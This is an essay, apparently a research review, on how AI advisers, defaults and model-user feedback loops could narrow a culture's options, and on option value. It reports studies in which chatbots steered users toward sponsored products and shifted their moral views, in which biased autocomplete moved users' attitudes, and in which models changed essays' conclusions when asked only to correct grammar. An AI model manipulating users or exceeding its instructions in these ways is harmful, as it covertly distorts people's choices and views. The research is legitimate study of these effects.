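Defaults are one kind of nudge, and researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. Mertens and colleagues combined 447 published effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. But journals more readily publish studies that find an effect, which inflates such averages. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) and got an average of 0.04. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that another team's correction gave −0.01.

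The corrected evidence against defaults is weaker than the title suggests. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the correction reduced the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues call the evidence on these nudges undecided. The statistics blog Data Colada objects to averaging such different studies at all, and the objection seems right here, because an average over food displays and pension plans can't show how well either works. Even critics who expect little from most nudges have made an exception for defaults.

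*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids publication bias by using the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that run behavioural trials for government agencies. Their 126 trials, covering 23 million people, raised the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Most of the government trials changed letters and other messages, so they are more a reason for caution about published effect sizes in general than a test of defaults.

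### Bing for ten dollars

A field experiment on search engines shows more clearly how a default affects people who are free to change it. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop internet users, nearly all of whom mostly used Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. They required one group to choose a search engine and helped with any change. Only 1.2% of the group's Google users chose Microsoft's Bing.

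Another group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and 81% of the Google users accepted. After that, nobody told them to do anything further, and they could return to Google at any time with a few clicks. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted, or about 37% of all the Google users in the group, were still using Bing.

Of the people who kept using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten or been too lazy to switch back. In a third group, people who had accepted money to use Bing for two weeks then had to choose a search engine, and 33% of them stayed with Bing. Almost all the people who chose without trying Bing rejected it, so trying it evidently changed some minds.

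Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching costs were negligible but that 34% of users were persistently inattentive. Inattention is related to effort, but making it easier to switch does not eliminate it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that Google benefits from being the default largely because its users never try the alternative and so continue to underrate it. None of the three usual explanations quite covers this effect, in which a default can preserve itself by determining which options people experience.

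The experiment also measured how much people cared which search engine they used. A $1 payment raised Bing's share among Google users to 31% for two weeks, so many were close to indifferent. Even $25 raised it only to 74%. People with strong preferences can still fail to opt out of a default if they are inattentive. When Allcott and colleagues simulated making Bing the default on every browser, its market share rose by 39 percentage points. The average user was worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people stayed with Bing although they strongly preferred Google.

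### When the assistant goes first

When an AI assistant ranks hotels, drafts a reply or fills in a form, its first proposal becomes the default. The work is already done, users usually take the proposal as a recommendation, and they tend to judge alternatives against it. Small design details can strengthen the default. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) notes that most commercial AI writing tools let people accept suggestions in a batch. A user may then be able to accept fifty changes with one click, but she would have to read all fifty to find the three she wants to reject.

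An assistant could weaken some defaults. Someone who has never got round to changing her pension contributions might simply ask an agent to do it, or the agent might remind her.

Putting an option first has little influence by itself. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book to receive from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. On an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books towards the top, 22.4% of people picked one. When a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, a difference that could be due to chance. Matz and colleagues similarly found that reordering a catalogue barely changed how unusual people's choices were.

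When the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%. Labelling those books as sponsored and warning people beforehand reduced it only to 55.5%, a drop that could again be chance. So an assistant's recommendation can have a large effect even where the order in which it lists options has a small one, at least for a choice as minor as a free e-book. Afterwards, people could swap their book for $1. Roughly two-thirds did, with no clear difference between those the chatbot had tried to persuade and the rest. When the people it had tried to persuade learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points.

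Order matters more when the AI system makes the choice. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) repeatedly asked language models to recommend one of two closely matched products, and varied which came first. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the first one 56.3% of the time, and about 65% of the time when little else separated them. They also measured how much more the first product could cost before a model stopped choosing it. For models that responded to price, being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, but for the smaller GPT-4o mini it was worth 14%.

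With eight products on a page, the effect can be much larger. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025) shuffled the products in a mock online shop and let AI agents buy. They estimate that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often in the middle of the top row. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column instead. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

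These models are well behind current ones. In the tests by Allouah and colleagues, newer models made fewer obvious mistakes, such as missing the cheapest of several identical items, so the position effects may have shrunk too. But if they persist, a page layout that would hardly influence a human shopper could determine what her agent buys. She might be free to return every item but never learn that she had a reason to.

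### One default for a hundred cities

A default that one supplier sets for millions of people differs from millions of separate defaults, even if each person is equally likely to keep the default in either case. Suppose 34 of the hundred cities are inattentive each decade (an illustrative figure taken from the search experiment), and the others choose as cities did before the advisers arrived. If each inattentive city keeps its own last choice, the overall shares can stay the same, with about 6.5 effective options.

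Suppose one company sets the same default for everyone. If it picks the option that was already the most popular, that option gets 34 + 0.3 × 66, or about 54 cities, and the effective number of options falls to about 4.6. If it picks an option that only five cities used to choose, that option gets about 37 cities and becomes the most common, but the effective number falls only to about 5.9. An auditor who measured only entropy would see a mild narrowing and miss that the company had changed which option was most common.

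Like common advice, a common default would have to hold about 90 cities to bring 93 to the most popular way. Defaults that strong are not unheard of in software. Network Law Review's *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* describes evidence from the US government's case against Microsoft in the 1990s. Internet Explorer's share rose from 20% to 90% at internet providers that distributed it as the default browser, and from 20% to 30% at the others. The difference is striking, although the comparison is not an experiment, because providers chose whether to sign up.

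A single supplier can also change everyone's default at once, perhaps without meaning to. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the agent switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, and sales in the mock shop moved to different products. If many suppliers each had their own agent, such accidents would tend to happen at different times and in different directions.

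### Things people care about

Most of the evidence for strong defaults comes from choices that people care little about, know little about or rarely think about. The median Chrome user would have accepted $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and few employees have firm views on which pension fund is best. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. In the organ donation research, the opt-out system reduced people's willingness to give a kidney to a friend or stranger more than to a close relative.

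An assistant may also have less room to set the default when people arrive with a view of their own. In the charity experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues, participants who were about to get advice first said how much they were inclined to give. That amount strongly predicted their final decision. The AI adviser endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

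None of these experiments gave people a default religion, a default marriage or a default way of bringing up their children, so figures from search engines should not be applied to such choices. The claim that defaults settle deeply held values needs evidence about those values. However, caring about a choice does not necessarily protect people from a default's influence. Parents may care enormously about schooling and still know little about how children fare in mixed-age groups. A council of such parents would pay attention when it voted, but it might well take the existing school as a sign of what works.

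People might also lack any experience of the alternatives. Google's users underrated Bing because they had never used it, and some changed their minds after using it for two weeks. Families can't try out a different childhood education so briefly. If a city has kept one kind of school for thirty years, most of its younger voters will have known no other, and they could pay full attention to a vote on schools and still choose the default.

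## Can a culture drift until an option is no longer considered?

Voters who have known only one kind of school can still hear about others. A councillor who has read about apprenticeships, or whose grandmother was an apprentice, may propose them at the next vote. Cultural drift could go further than a default and leave nobody who would propose them.

AI systems could speed this up through a feedback loop. A language model learns from what people have written. If most writing about childhood in the hundred cities praises mixed-age groups, and a little of it defends apprenticeships, the model will usually recommend mixed-age groups. Parents, teachers and journalists repeat the recommendation in their own words. The next model learns partly from their articles and speeches, which mention apprenticeships less often than before, so it mentions them less often too. After several rounds, the teachers'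 colleges drop their course on apprentice schools because nobody enrols, and the last people who ran such a school retire. Children then grow up without meeting anyone who could explain why apprenticeships once seemed a good idea, even though nobody ever banned them or argued against them.

The loop can work even if people write every word themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films and writes her own article about them. A detector of AI-generated text would not flag the article, even though ChatGPT chose the films. Writers who all rely on Google's top results have a similar effect, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

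A model's first answer can also be very lopsided. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) repeatedly asked two small models to list twenty languages. Italian came up hundreds of times and sign languages only once, although roughly as many people use a sign language as speak Italian.

### An adviser that learns from its users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* contains a mathematical model of the loop. One AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number, such as the share of apprentices who do well in later life. At each step, each person makes a rough observation and combines it with the AI system's current estimate. The AI system then combines everyone's estimates and reports the result back to them.

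The only mistake people in the model make is treating the AI system's estimate as independent evidence when it already includes their own earlier estimates. A council that hears its own opinion back therefore becomes overconfident. The AI system learns from that overconfidence and passes it on to every other council.

The outcome depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI system gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI system's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as strong. Each time confidence travels from the AI system to the people and back, it is multiplied by

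(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, fresh evidence eventually outweighs early estimates and everyone converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, old confidence grows exponentially while fresh evidence accumulates at a steady rate. Early estimates then outweigh everything people learn later, and the group settles on a false value with probability 1.

With a hundred cities and one adviser, the threshold is a weight of 0.1 in each direction. At 0.2 each, old confidence quadruples on every round trip, because 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. At 0.05 each, the product is 0.25, so old confidence shrinks to a quarter on every round trip and eventually fades. In a population of millions, much smaller weights would meet the condition, but *The Lock-in Hypothesis* points out that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. For example, a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a conversation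 with five friends.

The theorem shows only that the group won't settle on exactly the right number, so a "false" belief can still be close to the truth. If the truth is 61.2% and everyone becomes certain of 61.3%, they have locked in a false belief. The adviser pools a hundred councils' early observations, so if their errors are independent, most will cancel out and the result may be nearly right. The danger is greater when everyone starts with the same error. The model assumes that there is a true answer and that people never talk to one another. It leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI system learns from sources other than its users. The paper recognises both as forces against lock-in.

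The paper's simulations replace the numbers with opinions in ordinary language. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played members of the public with views on questions from a Reddit debating forum. In each round they consulted an authority, played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. One question was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring. The agents began in two opposed camps, averaging about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9. The group ended near one extreme or the other on all four questions.

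Double-counting can't fully explain this result, because it would make the group too sure of something close to its early average, and these agents moved a long way from that average. Much of the movement probably came from the way the language model rewrites opinions. The researchers had also told the agents how much to trust the authority, and copies of one model are more alike than people are. The simulation shows that a loop can produce near-unanimity, but it is poor evidence of how fast that would happen among people.

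### A million conversations

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* also looks for the loop in WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT's models through a separate website over a year. The researchers used AI to extract concepts from the messages and arranged the concepts in a tree, with related ones on neighbouring branches. They measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree, on a scale from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated). Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts that concern morality, politics or religion.

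If the loop exists, this diversity should fall over time. It fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Diversity should also fall faster after each new version, because the new version has learned from more recent human data. The evidence for this was better, as the trend bent downwards at all three version changes that the researchers could examine. The paper's abstract describes these as "sudden but sustained drops", but the statistical test measures a change in the slope, so it can't show that diversity fell sharply on the day of the change. On other measures of diversity, the results were weaker for one of the three changes.

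The researchers also followed the heaviest users individually, between 181 and 272 of them depending on the measure. Each new version was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the effect was statistically significant on only two. On those two it was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation judging by the variances in the published results. On the main measure the effect just missed significance (p = 0.07).

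Several other explanations are possible. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to another, which would change the mix of messages to each. Following the same users avoids counting newcomers with different interests, but the same person may bring different tasks to a new version. She may ask about code more often if it writes better code, or stop asking political questions if it refuses more of them. News events could also change the trend at the same time as an update. The researchers say they are not yet certain why the drops occur.

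The timing also fits the hypothesis poorly. According to OpenAI's documentation, the training text for the GPT-3.5 versions ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Users could have influenced those versions only through later training on people's ratings and conversations. WildChat is therefore weak evidence of the loop. For a stronger test, a company would have to give random groups of users differently trained models for a long time.

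### Forgetting the rare ideas

Peterson models how a society could lose unusual ideas even when people benefit from finding them. In what he calls knowledge collapse, the information available to people narrows over time, and so does their sense of what else is available and worth having. He observes that if everyone thinks some information isn't worth seeking out, "that theoretically available information is neglected and useless". Similarly, a way of schooling could remain formally open but be neglected because everyone thinks it isn't worth considering.

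In the model, 25 people can study in the traditional way, consult a cheaper AI system, or do nothing. Traditional study takes a random sample from a bell-shaped curve that represents everything there is to know. The AI system samples only from the middle of the curve, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the 100 latest samples. People earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so they have a reason to look for rare ideas when others neglect them.

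Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. When AI was no cheaper than traditional study, the gap was 0.09. A 20% discount on AI raised it to 0.22, and a 50% discount raised it to 0.40. (Peterson describes the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but it is 4.4 times.) The gap was smaller when people learned quickly which kind of study had proved valuable.

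The loss kept growing only when Peterson added new generations, each of which assumed that what its parents knew was the whole range of ideas and searched within it. Without new generations, people still neglected the rare ideas, but the damage levelled off. Peterson writes that a chain of AI systems could have the same effect much sooner, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on AI-edited sources.

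These results depend heavily on how much the AI system leaves out. A cut-off at 0.75 standard deviations removes more than two-fifths of the curve, and the effect was minimal when the cut-off was two standard deviations. Current chatbots could describe all eight ways of schooling to anyone who asked. A council would forget about apprenticeships only if it stopped asking about alternatives, which is easier to imagine after a few generations than after one.

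*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes another way such drift could happen. People who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everybody knows. A councillor who visits an apprentice school to decide how to vote may mention what she saw to teachers elsewhere. If an AI adviser spares her the visit, she may decide just as well, but she has no observations to pass on to the teachers. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, while very accurate AI makes them worse off. Once shared knowledge falls below a threshold, people have less reason to learn, so shared knowledge falls further.

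*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that this result depends on how much effort people give up when AI offers to do the work, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes that AI can't add to general knowledge, which is already wrong in some fields. The critique does cite supporting evidence, a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Later readers can use the answers posted there, but a chatbot's answer usually helps only the person who asked.

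The number of models matters too. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel (2025) divided a fixed body of text among varying numbers of models, then trained them over ten rounds on their own output. Performance deteriorated faster with a single dominant model than with a varied set. So the hundred cities would probably forget more slowly with several advisers, provided the advisers had learned different things.

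### The rise and fall of "delve"

Researchers can test parts of the loop separately, starting with whether people pick up a model's habits and keep them when not using it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied unscripted speech in about 825,000 podcast episodes. They estimated how common words characteristic of ChatGPT would have been without it, based on other words whose use had followed the same trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate within 18 months. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common.

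An experiment with 496 people supports a causal explanation. They played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for an object, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

However, the use of "delve" declined from mid-2024, and in science and technology podcasts it ended up 15% below the level expected without ChatGPT. The decline began when OpenAI released a new free model and many people had learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. Other words common in ChatGPT's writing, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed in common use. So drift can reverse within a couple of years if people notice it or the model changes, but people may not notice less famous cases.

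*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a more modest shift in 22 million words from conversational podcasts. Fourteen of the 20 AI-associated words became more common, five of them significantly, while their synonyms showed no overall trend. The study leaves open whether AI caused the change.

### From words to opinions

People can pick up a word without picking up an opinion, but AI also changes the positions they take in writing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who let it write much of the text than in the group without AI. But these heavy users chose to rely on it, and people with no strong opinion about money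 may be more inclined to do so. Those who used the chatbot mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the group without it.

Another test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, and had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise them. The students' own revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' revisions were larger and all went in much the same direction, often towards supporting the cars. Sometimes a model changed an essay's conclusion even though it was told to correct only the grammar. If the students had published the AI versions, later readers and later models would have learned from a narrower debate than the students had.

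AI may also be changing how institutions judge ideas. Detection software classified about 21% of the reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared AI and human reviews of the same papers and found that the AI reviews gave scores about a point higher, and put less weight on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility and scalability. Since reviewers help decide which research is published, a shift in their criteria could affect what later researchers read.

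Writing assistants can also affect writers' own stated views. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, some of whom received autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side of an issue such as the death penalty. Those people's views ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The shift occurred even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, and a warning that the AI could be wrong did not prevent it.

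Shifts in moral judgement may also last beyond a single sitting. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Two weeks later, the high ratings had fallen from about 7.5 to 7.0 and the low ones had risen from about 3.2 to 4.7.

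That is roughly what a culture losing its extremes would look like. But people who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has talked to them, and this could be mistaken for the chatbot's effect because it always pushed towards the middle. Teng and colleagues report extra checks that rule out this explanation, and ratings of acts that people discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change on average. Still, the sample is small, and in the larger experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a shift in values mostly faded by the next task.

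In both the autocomplete experiments and this one, the researchers told the AI to sway people. The essay revisions are better evidence about ordinary use, because nobody asked those models to favour self-driving cars. Nobody has yet traced an opinion all the way from a model to its users, into their writing and then into the next model.

### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson uses "cultural drift" for a separate claim that doesn't depend on AI. He compares cultures to species, which keep their useful traits only as long as natural selection removes harmful mutations. One family can't easily change a norm that everyone around it shares, such as how long children stay at school or when people marry, so selection has to act on whole cultures. Those with harmful norms shrink, go hungry or lose wars, and others replace them.

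For most of history, selection acted on many small, poor cultures. Hanson argues that trade, travel and mass media have since merged most of them into a few huge ones, while peace and wealth let cultures with harmful norms survive. Norms also change faster than they used to. With little to correct them, they drift, and Hanson sees falling birth rates as the main sign that this drift has become dangerous.

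In the feedback loop, an option disappears because people stop repeating it. Hanson's cultures could debate every option and still go wrong, because bad choices would go unpunished. If all the hundred cities adopted the same harmful kind of school, no city could see its mistake by comparing itself with a thriving neighbour. Hanson's drift also isn't necessarily lock-in. He thinks small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, may eventually displace the mainstream, which would bring back some abandoned ways of life.

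A culture can also correct itself by copying a more successful neighbour long before it dies out. Selection does not necessarily favour good norms, since slave-holding empires prospered for centuries when selection among cultures was strong.

### Options that came back

The end of slavery is the best reason to doubt that drift can close off an option for good. In 1700, slavery was legal and profitable throughout Europe's American colonies, and hardly anyone in power considered ending it. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, and by 1888 slavery was illegal everywhere in the Americas. If abolition could become law after so little early support, then an option like apprenticeship could surely return even after people had stopped considering it.

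But abolition was never unthinkable to everyone. Enslaved people did not need anyone to suggest freedom to them, and those who rose up in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 went on to found Haiti. In 1688, four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery for their local Quaker meetings. Most Quakers ignored such protests for decades, but Quaker meetings and printers helped keep the argument going until the movement adopted it. An option with almost no support can return if some people suffer from its absence, or if a small group continues to defend it.

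The neglected ways of schooling may have fewer such defenders. A child who is miserable in a mixed-age group knows something is wrong, but she may not know she would have flourished as an apprentice. People are unlikely to campaign for a benefit they have never heard of. The cities would lose their equivalent of the Quakers if the few remaining enthusiasts also took their ideas from the shared adviser.

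History also makes lost options look easier to recover than they are, because people remember the ones that came back. Peterson lists languages, religious beliefs and artistic practices that have left no trace in any known source. He also mentions Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BCE that the planets move around the sun. The idea did not prevail until modern times, and Peterson suggests that people might have reconsidered it sooner if they had not neglected Aristarchus's writings. AI could make such forgetting less likely, since a model trained on old books can explain a forgotten idea in seconds to anyone who thinks to ask about it.

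### The roulette wheel

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill answers the historical argument by arguing that past change doesn't guarantee future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles in one slot. He expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

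The roulette wheel comparison shows only that a constantly changing process can stop. A wheel stops because of friction and because nobody keeps pushing it, so MacAskill has to explain what would end the forces that keep changing society. He answers that society has kept changing because people have so far died, failed to control their children's values, and faced upheaval from inventions and rivals, and that advanced technology could end all of this. Most of the mechanisms he describes go beyond soft lock-in, though.

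| Mechanism | What would hold values in place | Is it soft? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run institutions | AI systems enforce a constitution or treaty | No, it relies on enforcement |
| Global concentration of power | A ruler or state has no rivals | Partly, but rulers can also suppress dissent |
| Strong defences | Nobody can conquer anyone else's territory | No, it relies on force |
| Designed beings | Makers choose the preferences of new minds | Only if designing a preference removes no option |
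| Self-modification | People fix their own beliefs or preferences | Only if people can still undo it |
| Immortality | The same people keep the same values | Yes, if they simply don't change their minds |
| Technological maturity | No new inventions upset the existing order | Yes |

Immortality and technological maturity are the clearest soft mechanisms. They remove things that would otherwise disturb an agreement but don't create the agreement, so they would produce soft lock-in only if convergent advice, defaults or the feedback loop had already narrowed people's choices. Even then, immortal people could change their minds, and a new argument can unsettle a society even without new technology.

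Cases where minds are designed are harder to classify. A city that gave its children an unshakeable preference for mixed-age groups would have done far more than advise them, but it would not have banned anything. MacAskill also imagines people making their own convictions permanent under social pressure, perhaps to prove their loyalty. This could start with each person free to refuse and end with a population whose convictions no argument could change.

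Without such technology, the cities would still get new voters every generation. MacAskill thinks this has been an important source of change, and mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. In Peterson's model, however, new generations make the narrowing grow. Young people are less attached to their parents' views, but they also don't remember the alternatives their parents rejected. Their arrival should weaken the pattern if they learn about childhood from many sources, but may strengthen it if they learn mainly from the advisers that taught their parents.

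Immortality would stop both effects. The cities would keep the voters who remembered apprentice schools, but anyone who wanted those schools back would have to persuade the people who had voted against them.

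## When does it matter that an option will never be chosen?

Suppose the hundred cities still pay for a small college that trains teachers for apprentice schools, although no city has run such a school for thirty years. A councillor proposes closing the college to save money. The cities would lose something only if apprenticeship might prove better than what they do now and they would then switch to it. Economists have worked out what an option is worth to people who may learn more later, but they assume that those people would switch if the option proved better.

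### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies the choice between developing a piece of wild land and preserving it. Nobody can undo the development, but people who preserve the land can still develop it later. They don't yet know how much the wild land will be worth to them, but they will find out later.

Suppose a dam would bring in 20 in the first period and 50 in the second. The untouched valley brings in nothing in the first period and is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0 in the second. A planner who works with averages puts the valley's later value at 50, the same as the dam's, so she builds now and gets 70 in total. A planner who expects to learn the valley's value can wait, then keep the valley if it is worth 100, or build the dam then and get 50 if it is worth nothing. Waiting gives her 75 on average, 5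 more than building now.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula, written here with D and P for the later benefits of development and preservation and E for an average:

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

A person who learns the facts and then picks the better option gets E[max(D, P)] on average. If she commits today to whichever option looks better on average, she gets max(E[D], E[P]). In the valley, the difference is 75 − 50 = 25. The difference can never be negative, because someone who has learned the facts could ignore them and do what she would have done anyway. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher, used only the averages.

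The OECD advises analysts to add this kind of value when a decision is uncertain and irreversible and there is a chance to learn more. According to Fisher, being able to wait is valuable only because the decision-maker will learn by waiting, and learning is valuable only because she can still act on what she learns. But the formula also assumes that she will act on it, since "max" means that she always takes the better option.

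Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people choose between menus from which they will pick later. A diner who has to book a restaurant a week ahead may prefer one that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only fish or only steak, because she doesn't know what she will feel like eating. Kreps showed that people with such preferences, if they are consistent in a certain way, behave as if they had a list of possible future moods and valued a menu by the best dish it offers in each mood. A dish that isn't the best in any mood adds nothing. The theorem covers only the choice of restaurant, so the diner might pay extra for the longer menu every week and still order steak every time out of habit.

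### Deciders who would notice

Suppose there is a 30% chance that apprenticeship is better than the usual school by 100 units, and a 70% chance that it is worse by 100. Future deciders will get some evidence about which is true. Let a be the chance that they adopt apprenticeship if it is better, and b the chance that they adopt it if it is worse. Compared with always keeping the usual school, their average gain is

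0.3 × 100 × a − 0.7 × 100 × b = 30a − 70b

Responsiveness is the difference a − b. The gain depends on what kind of people the deciders are:

| Deciders | Adopt it if better (a) | Adopt it if worse (b) | Adopt it overall | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infallible | 100% | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Attentive | 90% | 2% | 28.4% | 25.6 |
| Followers of fashion | 28.4% | 28.4% | 28.4% | −11.4 |
| Set in their ways | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

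The infallible deciders get the full option value in Fisher's sense, and the attentive ones get most of it. Followers of fashion adopt apprenticeship as often as attentive deciders do, so their entropy of choice is the same, about 0.86 bits, but the followers would be better off without the option. Fisher's proof that option value is never negative therefore doesn't apply to people who choose badly.

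Even deciders who respond somewhat to whether apprenticeship is better can lose by having the choice. Those who would adopt it 90% of the time if it were better come out ahead only if they would adopt it less than about 39% of the time if it were worse. Eager reformers who are right slightly more often than they are wrong could easily lose.

Attentive deciders can look the same as deciders who are set in their ways. If apprenticeship is in fact worse, about two attentive cities in a hundred adopt it, and anyone who knew the facts about schools could have predicted this. An auditor who saw only the votes would find an entropy of 0.14 bits and might conclude that the choice was effectively predetermined. In a sense it was, but the cities lost nothing, because they would have voted differently if apprenticeship had been better. The chance that a rejected option was the better one falls from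 30% to about 4% when attentive deciders reject it, but stays at 30% when the deciders are set in their ways, because they would have rejected it in any case.

It matters that nobody will choose an option if they would not choose it even when it was best. The college is worth up to 25.6 units if the future deciders are attentive, and nothing if they are set in their ways. If they are followers of fashion, the cities should close it. Nobody knows who the deciders will be. If there is a one-in-ten chance that they will be attentive, and they will otherwise ignore the college, keeping it is worth about 2.6 units. That may be more than a small college costs, but it is much less than someone might estimate by counting open options.

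### Deciding later whether to go on

Some people use option value to argue for preventing human extinction. They grant that nobody knows whether the long-run future will contain more good than bad. But extinction is irreversible, whereas survivors could later choose to die out, or not to spread into space, if they learned that this was best. On this argument, even someone who fears that the future will be bad should want humanity to survive and make a better-informed decision.

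*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people in a terrible future would probably have neither the ability nor the motivation to stop, since the future would hardly have become so terrible if they had both. The post quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who think that reducing extinction risk is good on balance but that option value is a weak reason for it. They argue that anyone unselfish enough to give up space for moral reasons would probably settle it fairly decently anyway. They expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as AI systems with the wrong goals, which would not use the option.

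The critics mainly argue that responsiveness is lowest where it would do the most good. Suppose 20% of all futures turn out bad. Careful people run half of all futures and would stop any bad ones, while indifferent people run the other half and would never stop any. If bad futures were equally common in both halves, the option to stop would prevent half of them. But careful people presumably let fewer futures go bad. If 1% of their futures turn out bad, compared with 39% of the others, the total is still 20%, but the option prevents only one bad future in forty.

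Lukas Gloor, whom the post also quotes, thinks the option value argument keeps some force. Even after long reflection, some risk of terrible outcomes would remain, and our descendants may discover considerations that change how we should think about it. These seem to be cases in which well-meaning people make an honest mistake. The argument works best there, because such people would want to know about their mistake and would act on what they learned. The objection is strongest when a future goes bad because the people in charge don't care. None of this is a case for extinction, and the post recommends only that people also work directly on preventing the worst futures.

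The cities could have a similar problem. A school that taught children never to question their elders would raise voters who were unlikely to notice the school's faults. The city with this school would most need the right to change schools but would be the least likely to use it.

A commenter on the post adds that the argument works best when a person keeps her own options open, because she can expect her later self to share most of her aims. Humanity isn't a single person, and the commenter doesn't trust it to make the choices he or she would make. It would not be very reassuring if machines that wanted only to make paperclips held a long reflection on whether the clips should be green or blue.

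### Could or would?

People who say that humanity can always decide later are talking about what later people could do, while their critics are talking about what those people would do. Moral philosophers have argued about this difference for decades, mostly over the case of Professor Procrastinate. Baker's *Knowing Yourself* retells the version that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986. An editor invites Procrastinate to review a friend's new book. The friend thinks clearly but writes murkily, and Procrastinate could bring out merits that other reviewers would miss. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and nothing prevents him from doing so. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and the book will get no review, which is the worst outcome.

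Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action he could carry out. Actualists say he should decline, because what would actually happen if he declined is better than what would actually happen if he accepted.

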